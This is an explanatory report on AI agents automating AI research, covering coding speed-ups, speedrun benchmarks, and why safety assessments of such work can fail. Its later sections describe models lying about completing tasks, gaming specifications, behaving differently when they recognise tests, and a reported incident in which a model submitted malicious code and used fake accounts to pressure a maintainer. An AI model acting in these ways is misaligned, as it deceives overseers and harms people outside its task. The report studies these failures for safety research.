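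Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, which could be too low because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's estimate. Someone who believed that AI code was 1.5 times as wordy, and that half of the remaining increase was worthless, would count only 2.7 times as much useful code and get an uplift of 1.6. An uplift above two is therefore plausible, but the line count alone can't establish it.

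The figure also applies to individual researchers, whereas a company's overall progress depends on computing power as well.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still have to set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

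### Code that runs but produces a false result

Code that passes its tests can still be bad. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for a standard benchmark. In research, the most harmful mistakes let the program run and produce a plausible number. Users of a commercial product may notice when it gives wrong answers, but researchers run an experiment because they don't know the answer, so they can mistake the effect of a bug for a real result.

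In a hypothetical example, an agent tests a fix for sycophancy on 200 questions that a model answers correctly at first. The test script shows the model its own answer and then the user's objection, and counts how often the model gives in. To save memory, the script keeps only the first 300 tokens of each conversation. The original model gives short answers, so every objection fits, and the model gives in 120 times (60%).

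The fix is to train the model on long, carefully reasoned answers that stand firm. Afterwards the model's own answers are longer, and in 130 of the 200 conversations the script cuts off the objection, so the model never receives it and can't give in. The model gives in to 42 of the other 70 objections, which is still 60%, but the script reports 42 out of 200, or 21%. The fix appears to have cut sycophancy by almost two thirds, although it has only changed the length of the answers.

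A known-answer test would catch this. The researchers replace the model with a few lines of code that always adopt the user's latest suggestion, so the correct result is 100%. On conversations with the trained model's long answers, the script reports 35%, because only 70 conversations still contain a suggestion. On short made-up conversations, it would report 100% and the researchers would miss the bug, so the test has to use realistic conversations.

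An ablation removes the component thought to cause the effect. Here, the researchers could train another copy of the model on equally long answers that contain no examples of standing firm. If the rate still falls to 21%, those examples are not the reason. The researchers would then have reason to investigate length, but not proof of a bug, since longer answers might really make a model steadier.

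In an independent reimplementation, someone writes the test again from a description of the experiment, without seeing the original code. The new script gives 60%, and the researchers can read a conversation on which the two versions disagree and see that the objection is missing. Another agent can do this, preferably with a different model and different software libraries so that it is less likely to repeat the original mistake.

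The simplest check is to read exactly what the model received. With 130 of 200 conversations cut short, the chance that five chosen at random are all intact is about half a percent.

Bugs can also hide a real effect. If code that should remove a pattern from a model's activations changes only a copy of the activations, the model behaves as before, and the researchers may conclude that the pattern doesn't matter. The known-answer test here is to replace the activations with random numbers. If the model still writes sensible text, the code isn't changing the activations the model uses.

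Automated search makes bugs that inflate scores more dangerous, because it keeps whatever scores highest. If 2% of attempts contain such a bug, a search with 150 attempts has a 95% chance of including at least one, and that attempt may well rank first. Anthropic's August study reduced this risk by scoring every model with the same separate program, so a mistake in an agent's own code could not cause its results to be miscounted. However, a mistake in the shared program would affect every attempt, so it is the code most worth checking by hand before the search begins.

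Fast coding greatly reduces the time these checks take. In the illustrative 100-day project, agents reduce implementation from 30 days to three. Writing all the code a second time, even after the first version is finished, would lengthen the project from 51 days to 54 and lower its speed-up from 1.96 to 1.85.

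## Running experiments and deciding what to try next

Once the code works, a research agent repeats a loop of four steps:

1. It tests the premise of an idea cheaply, for example with a small simulation or a short training run.
2. If the premise holds, it runs the full experiment.
3. It reads the logs, which record how the training went, to find out why the experiment succeeded or failed.
4. It uses this diagnosis to choose the next trial.

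Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives an example from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The AI model Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights. The trial run ended with a loss, or measure of error, of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual optimizer. Kimi K3 then built a toy problem on which SOAP failed in the same way, and found that SOAP's adjustments pointed almost at right angles to the direction that reduces the error. After Kimi K3 fixed this bug, the loss fell to 3.57. That was still worse than 3.31, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP, having ruled out the bug as the reason for rejecting it.

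A test that takes little compute can also be misleading. In another run, Kimi K3 adjusted a formula inside the usual optimizer until it worked almost perfectly in a simulation. In real training, the adjusted formula did slightly worse than the original.

### Which parts of the loop have to wait

Agents can test the premises of many ideas at once, or run one method with many different settings. But each idea needs a small test of its premise, then a full run, then a diagnosis of that run before the next trial can start. Combining improvements also takes several rounds, because a change can make an earlier one useless. Kimi K3, for instance, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new one made them unnecessary.

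Agents need to run each method several times because results vary by chance, but with enough GPUs they can do these runs in parallel, so eight take no longer than one. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, although the target was 3.28. It chose this margin so that a method would pass by luck only about once in a thousand times, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. If a new method really does lower the loss by 0.001 and an agent runs the old and new methods once each, the new one will still look worse about 29% of the time. Three runs of each reduce this to 17%, and eight reduce it to 6%.

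The number of trials that can build on each other depends on how long each one takes:

*successive trials = time available ÷ (training + wait for the behaviour to appear + everything else)*

In Anthropic's August study, agents trained each model for about half an hour. If an agent needs another hour to score the model, read the logs and write the next method, it can run 480 trials in sequence in 30 days. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for three days, the agent can run only nine trials in those 30 days, even if each fix still takes half an hour to train.

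| When the behaviour appears | Next trial ready at once | Next trial ready after an hour | Next trial ready after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1,440 | 480 | 29 |
| After three days | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| After a week | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The last column might describe a person who works on the problem during office hours. Replacing that person with an agent that needs an hour of work per trial allows over 16 times as many trials if the behaviour appears immediately, but only two more trials if it takes three days to appear. A hundred agents could test 900 fixes for the three-day failure in a month, but they would still have only nine rounds of results to learn from.

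If a behaviour occurs in one run in twenty, researchers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can do these runs at the same time, so a rare failure requires more computing power but not more time. If a failure takes days to appear, researchers could save the state of the task after two days and start every test from there, but they would miss any effect of the fix on the first two days.

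### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows

The main version of the speedrun measures how long it takes to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight GPUs. Every record comes with public code, so researchers can compare people and agents on the same problem. In April 2026, METR analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing techniques a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest a further 1.6 times.

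Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, always alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but they looked much like a random selection of recent human records. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. The records don't include failed attempts or the agents' cost.

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Suppose an agent speeds up training by 2% with its first $1,000 and then finds no further improvements. If people need $2,500 for each 1%, they match the agent at $5,000, which is its expenditure horizon.

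The figure of $2,500 is METR's own rough estimate. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates from the code suggested about 16 hours of work per 1%, which METR valued at $150 an hour. METR then had six models improve the record program from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The results for the best two depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

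| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the longest horizon METR measured at $2,500 corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". An exception was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the maintainer liked.

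The two contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs across all their records. For most of the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks the agents ran experiments inefficiently because they had 32 GPUs available at all times. It expects a better set-up would make the agents cheaper without greatly increasing the largest speed-up they find.

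### Newer models on the same contest

Prime Intellect, an AI company, used another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes and mainly rewards better optimizers. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May 2026 two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

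By August, the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then did 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method existed. The table shows what share of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps each model closed in its best run.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run in days |
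|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

The final results favour models that ran for longer, because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs. The results after 24 hours are a fairer comparison and also show a large advantage for the newer Claude models. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or eight percentage points, so the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance.

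None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, which resembled published techniques, so the large differences in their results came from how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models gave up on a family of ideas after one bad run, or treated crashes in their own code as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times before deciding, and did eight runs only when the extra precision was likely to matter.

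After adding an improvement, the strongest models also checked whether the older ones still helped, and they retried rejected ideas when the rest of the method had changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had previously examined under an older method. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

These percentages are not comparable with METR's results, because METR's agents started from a recent record, while Prime Intellect's started far behind the best human result and could catch up by rediscovering what people already knew. Another contest provides some evidence that newer models can also improve on the best human work. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), models tried to beat the record of 1.98 seconds for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of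 small pictures. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat it, but Fable reduced the time by 7.6%. However, people had to regrade Fable's solution because it had also exploited gaps in the rules.

### Research questions without a score

In a speedrun, an agent gets a score after every run. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions that have no such score. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

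The study, part of a project called CRUX, used two questions. The first, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether people can divide a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because such traits affect, for example, how readily a model exploits flaws in its training. The second, from the University of Toronto, was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data.

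Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent had five days, later extended to six, along with $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and full web access.

The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents nevertheless handled the engineering themselves, repairing faulty GPU environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. One grader also saw significance in the minor finding that training a model to adopt the style of a misaligned AI did not make it misbehave more broadly.

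Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five failures:

- Poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents dismissed hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented these weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to problems. The agents could have AI reviewers assess their drafts, and these raised many of the same objections as the graders. But the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments.
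- Ineffective backtracking. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, instead of starting again.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline.
- Instruction drift, meaning that the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers also exceeded the page limit.

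These failures wasted time available for successive trials. The agent working on personality began its most ambitious late test, which took nine hours on three GPUs, only after the researchers had extended the deadline. The test failed, and the agent recorded the result and finished. Thirteen tests of that length could have run one after another in the original five days.

To check whether the agent software had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. A program restarted the agent if it stopped early. This agent found a dataset with real changes, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first agent, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly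 on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for a larger test of the best one.

Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agent's instructions also required a paper, which may have encouraged it to turn a failed search into a general negative claim. But the AI reviewers raised similar objections, so the graders' preferences probably don't fully explain the low scores.

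### What newer models have changed

Newer models have made some of these findings out of date. The four modest agent records that METR analysed in April no longer show how much agents can contribute to the speedrun. The expenditure horizons from July are probably also too short for current agents, since Fable improved on the CIFAR-10 record, which the two best models METR tested had failed to do.

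Fable 5 and Opus 5 also seem less prone to two of the failures in the CRUX study. They kept making progress for days and returned to ideas they had rejected. However, they had a score to guide them, and Prime Intellect's software sent them a reminder of the goal when they got stuck. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test both models on further unpublished papers, which would show whether they work as persistently without a score.

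The lack of new methods from AI agents has lasted longer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test of whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This first version of the test covers only one technique, so the percentage may be very different for others.

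### Free or fixed workflows

Agents should be free to choose the order of their steps. Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence makes agents rush into expensive runs before testing an idea's premise. This finding comes from development runs, not a full comparison, but Prime Intellect also saw agents build useful simulations without being told to.

An agent can choose the order of its steps and still work within fixed limits. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but allowed a subagent (a helper that the main agent can start) to end this period early. Important rules should be part of the software. For example, a program can reject a paper that is too long, reserve part of the budget for a large final test, and show the agent how many more runs of the current length it has time for.

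### How agents should share findings

Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing results among agents. In the first, agents searched a database by keyword. In the second, they could send more complex queries to a search service, but still used little more than keywords. The third, which copied all findings into every agent's own workspace, worked best. An agent could browse the findings and come across something it would not have known to look for.

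Letting agents share files they are still editing is riskier. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, an agent found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected one of its subagents. It later told new subagents to analyse the work without editing files or starting runs. Each agent should therefore have its own copy of the code and share finished results.

A shared entry should include the exact method, the number of runs, the variation between them and the relevant logs, so that other agents can judge whether a failed idea deserves another attempt. If the entry is only "row normalization doesn't work", one agent's bug could lead every other agent to avoid a good idea.

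### When to stop pursuing an idea

An agent should find out why a trial failed before abandoning the idea behind it. Wen and colleagues contrast this with evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and modifies the ideas with the best scores but ignores the logs. If training fails because the adjustments to the weights grow too large, such a program may discard an approach that needed only a different setting. An agent can find the cause in the logs, change the setting and try again.

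A laboratory also needs a rule for ending a search. When the cost of human progress is known, METR's method suggests stopping the agent once people could achieve the next improvement for less. Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent gains another 0.3% every time its total spending doubles. Going from $500 to $1,000 costs $500 for a gain that would cost people $750, so the agent should continue. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 costs $1,000 for the same gain, so people should take over.

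For questions without a score, a laboratory could review progress after a fixed share of the time, say a third. If it has only negative results from small tests by then, a new agent that has not seen the failed attempts can propose a different approach. The agents in the CRUX study could start helpers with no knowledge of earlier attempts, but rarely used them this way.

### When to move to larger models

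Researchers can test a promising method on a larger model while agents continue the search on small ones, and so learn early whether results on small models hold on larger ones. The method should first have beaten the old one in repeated runs by more than chance would explain, because otherwise researchers may run an expensive test on a method that is no better.

Some improvements found on small models carry over to larger ones. The optimizer Muon, for example, began as a contribution to the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The speedrun's maintainer considered the agents' fine adjustments less useful for other models. A method that changes how a model learns is therefore a better candidate for an early test than retuned settings that raise the score slightly.

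It also makes sense to take a few methods that failed on the small model, such as the reinforcement learning approaches in Anthropic's April study, and try them on the larger one. Testing only small models would not show whether these methods work on more capable ones. For failures that take days to appear, even a few such tests could take much of a month if run one after another, so researchers should run them in parallel.

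## Interpreting results and judging what they show about safety

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment even when it runs without bugs and produces a correct score. Suppose a team wants to train a coding agent to be honest about its failures. The problem is real. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. In this hypothetical case, the team gives its agent 100 impossible tasks and asks for a report on each. The agent falsely claims success in 60 reports before training and 12 after.

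However, 80 of the tasks are in almost empty folders, like the training tasks, and the agent has learned to admit failure only in such folders. It is honest about all 80 but lies about 12 of the other 20, which is still 60%. Customers rarely have almost empty folders, so the agent would usually be as dishonest with them as before.

The researchers could discover this by comparing the two kinds of folder, but only if they realize that folders might matter. Agents can test many explanations at once, but somebody first has to think of them, and no score shows whether the list is complete.

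A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Part of the improvement they measured after training models against covert actions may therefore come from the models recognising the test. The paper also describes an experiment in which noticing the test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

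Suspecting a test does not change every kind of behaviour. *Trilemma* (2026) placed AI agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Among the agents that deceived someone, those that suspected a test were as likely to make an outright false claim as those that did not. This comparison does not show whether suspicion changes how often agents deceive. Two DeepSeek models also accounted for 71 of the 90 cases of suspicion, so the effect of suspicion is hard to separate from differences between models.

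### How a wrong safety assessment could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that mistakes like these could lead a developer to release a dangerous model even if its research agents mean no harm. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Before a new generation is released, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely the new model is to be safe. For Bowkis and colleagues, this means the probability that it is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument has five steps:

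1. Researchers have to rely on alignment proxies. Besides honesty tests, these include experiments on models that they deliberately train to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activations.
2. Somebody has to judge how much each result shows about the situations that matter, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task that people tend to get wrong in systematic ways.
3. Agents that learn from human feedback pick up the same flaws, and reviewers who share those flaws do not notice the resulting errors.
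4. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose such errors. In alignment, the failure that exposes the error could be a catastrophe.
5. A safety assessment can therefore pass extensive human checks, show a low risk and still be badly wrong.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the problem in the first step as a trade-off between getting direct feedback and collecting it safely. Releasing a model and watching what happens gives the most direct evidence but carries the greatest risk. Safer tests differ from real use in ways that researchers must allow for. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of safety researchers, mentions evaluations that give a model a fraction of the computing power it gets in deployment. frmsaul's *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) notes that it is hard to devise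 a score for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

For the second step, Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Experts can thus share a mistake for decades. But physicists did eventually correct this one, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step, that alignment researchers can't wait for real-world results to reveal their mistakes.

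For now, people make most of the important judgements, such as whether a result is likely to hold outside the experiment and whether there is enough evidence to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this work, including inventing new measures and writing the safety assessments. People would then act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. A hidden flaw in an agent's measure would affect every method that other agents optimised for that measure.

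### Why people may miss more of the agents' errors

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. One is that training pushes agents towards work that reviewers approve of. Suppose agents' reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes errors of each kind at the same rates, five obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Reviewers now find nine and miss 41, so the number found has fallen by 82% but the number missed has fallen by only 18%. A laboratory that judged its agents by the errors it found would greatly overestimate the improvement.

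Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer who knows about this problem can easily fix it. It is harder to guard against subtler clues, such as a writing style that reveals that another AI system wrote the scenario.

The amount of research makes both problems worse. Reviewers may have to hurry, and a safety assessment based on thousands of studies can contain connections that nobody notices. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. In Anthropic's August study, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 both invented the training methods and checked the code for rule violations.

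Agents may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow at all. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who now works on alignment at Anthropic, does not expect this to be a problem at first. Leike argues that people will be able to understand the work of an agent about as good at alignment research as they are, because it is their own field. If so, people have a chance to check the first such agents before relying on them to align more capable ones.

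Most of these reasons are predictions. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch, and they report no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors made by people and errors made by agents. Researchers could run one by planting known errors in both kinds of work.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Correct studies can also lead to a wrong overall assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident.

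The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that the model is misaligned divided by the probability that it is not. If each of ten independent studies halves the odds, the combined effect is to divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would lower a 50% risk to about 0.1%. But if all ten studies rest on the same evidence, such as one set of conversations with the model, they halve the odds only once, and the risk falls only to 33%.

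A shared assumption usually has an effect somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that, if the assumption is right, an aligned model always passes each study and a misaligned model passes half the time, independently of the other studies. If the assumption is wrong, every model passes everything. If q is the probability that the assumption is wrong, n favourable studies divide the odds of misalignment by this factor:

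*factor = 1 ÷ (q + (1 − q) ÷ 2ⁿ)*

| What ten favourable studies have in common | Odds of misalignment divided by | Risk, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| An assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong | 91 | 1.1% |
| An assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| All their evidence | 2 | 33% |

The factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ q, however many studies there are. If q, the chance that the assumption is wrong, is 10%, ten more studies of the same kind raise the factor only from 9.9 to 10. Research that reduced q to 1% would raise the factor to 91. Agents can quickly produce the ten extra studies, but somebody has to notice the assumption before anyone can test it.

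In practice, nobody knows q, and the connections between papers can be more complicated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on each other even if no two papers appear related. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, all the papers that had ruled this out would become unreliable together. Safety engineers map such dependencies with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, but these can include only dependencies that somebody has thought of. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify it, but if an agent selects the papers, people have to trust its selection.

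*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between the models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they deal with harm that depends on context. Eight good results may therefore be closer to three pieces of evidence than eight. Overlap alone doesn't make the benchmarks wrong, because they can agree when they all measure something real. But comparing models can't reveal a flaw that affects every model equally.

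Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. A laboratory could spend the savings on a different kind of evidence.

### How far ordinary scientific checks can help

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human science has many of the same faults. Some fields, such as psychology, have struggled to correct them because their hypotheses are hard to verify. The dispute is about whether automation makes these faults worse. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of alignment research because it resembles other sciences whose results people have learned to evaluate.

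A reply to Leike's post disagrees, arguing that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research, that protection disappears. A laboratory can restore part of it by having another developer's model repeat the analysis and asking people outside the project to look for shared assumptions. This helps less if all the models learned from similar data or if the outsiders hold the same assumptions.

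People could also respond to unreliable research by giving it less weight. If a laboratory counted each of ten independent studies as dividing the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, the ten studies together would divide the odds by only 2.6. The laboratory would avoid false confidence but lose much of the benefit of automation. It would also have to decide how much to discount each study, which is another judgement that is hard to check.

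Breaking a judgement into smaller questions can make it easier. In the coding agent example, reviewers could ask whether the tasks were really impossible, whether the scoring program detected every false claim, whether the result was the same in cluttered folders, and whether the agent's reasoning mentioned a test. Different people or agents can answer these questions at the same time. Reviewers would still have to judge whether honest reports about failed coding tasks show anything about honesty when far more is at stake.

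The reply to Leike's post questions whether reviewers can isolate the difficult judgements in this way. Even an agent that only writes code makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, and nobody has time to check them all. Reviewers can still concentrate on the choices that could reverse the conclusion. An agent could list these, but it might omit the one that matters.

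### What Petri audits add

Automated audits show how a model behaves over a whole conversation, not only how it answers a fixed set of questions. In Anthropic's tool Petri, an AI auditor works from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor also plays the users and simulates the results of any software tools. According to Anthropic, researchers can test many ideas about a model with only minutes of hands-on work.

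Leike calls automated auditing the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, the novelty filter improved the benchmark score for sycophancy, but the resulting method did barely better than no training in an automated audit with Petri. The audit was an independent check because the agents had not optimised for Petri scores. Petri scores from the runs where they did are not independent evidence.

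The auditor and judge are also AI systems and may share blind spots with the model they test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every model in 181 situations, and three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated all 362 conversations per model. The result depends less on one model's opinion, but this doesn't help if all the judges misunderstand the same behaviour.

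A larger problem is that models often recognise the audit as a test. Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions to make them more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%, while most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several models took fewer unrequested drastic actions, but this was not necessarily an improvement. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that opportunities for such actions had become so hard to notice that some models had probably missed them.

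In a later project, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The audits' "realism win rate", which measures how often a judge shown both an audit and real use mistakes the audit for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. At 50%, the judge would be unable to tell the two apart. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Recognising the test may have little effect on reward hacking, or the audits may still not have been realistic enough to reveal an effect. A newer Petri add-on called Dish runs the tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use.

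Leike's best guess is that test recognition contributed only slightly to the improvement in Claude models during 2025. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests, and the model became less likely to suspect a test and less misaligned. If it had behaved well mainly because it suspected tests, it should have behaved worse after the removal. But removing the data may have changed other things, and models have become more capable since. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates and does not always mention it.

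Another response is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* reports that, in several cases, training on documents about cooperating with evaluators closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. This would make audits more informative, but somebody would have to confirm that the training also works on models that are better at hiding that they suspect a test.

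### What an audit can miss

An incident in July 2026 shows why a good audit result is not enough to establish that a model is safe. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Mythos 5 attacked people outside a cybersecurity test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm. Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 as roughly as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models, though it had also warned of occasional reckless actions.

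Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results for models from other developers.

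This makes test recognition harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it believes that nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated, since the same reasoning can lead a model to attack real people.

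An audit score also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would cause. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by a wide margin but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but causes 30 times as much harm each time, expected harm triples even though the audit score improves.

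### Training agents to judge the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to do fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One is to train them on similar tasks whose answers people can check, and hope that the skill transfers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use what it learned about models to design a better test. Chen and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which a model predicts a new AI system's failures from those of earlier versions. Researchers can check such predictions against existing systems.

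It is hard to know whether the skill has transferred. An agent could perfectly predict the results of a flawed honesty test without having learned about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues also don't accept agents' success at writing as evidence of transfer, because people can judge writing well enough to train agents on it directly. Developers would need either a reliable theory of how training generalises or another way to evaluate the difficult task.

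Their other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single disputed step that a person can check. This works best if the claim follows from its steps, as in a proof. In a safety assessment, experts may disagree about an individual step, such as how relevant an experiment is. The steps also yield probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine them. Even if people knew that each of ten studies alone halved the odds, they would still need to know how much the studies overlap. Ten independent studies would divide the odds by 1,024, but ten that provided the same evidence would divide them only by 2.

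Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on difficult fuzzy tasks even though its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He suspects the available practice tasks do not benefit from reasoning, so the oversight techniques had little to improve. But he does not think automated alignment research has to wait for a solution. Researchers can write detailed grading criteria, have agents optimise for them, and revise them whenever agents find a way to exploit them. They can also have agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition protects against chance results and some coding mistakes, but it does not make an assumption that all the runs share more likely to be right.

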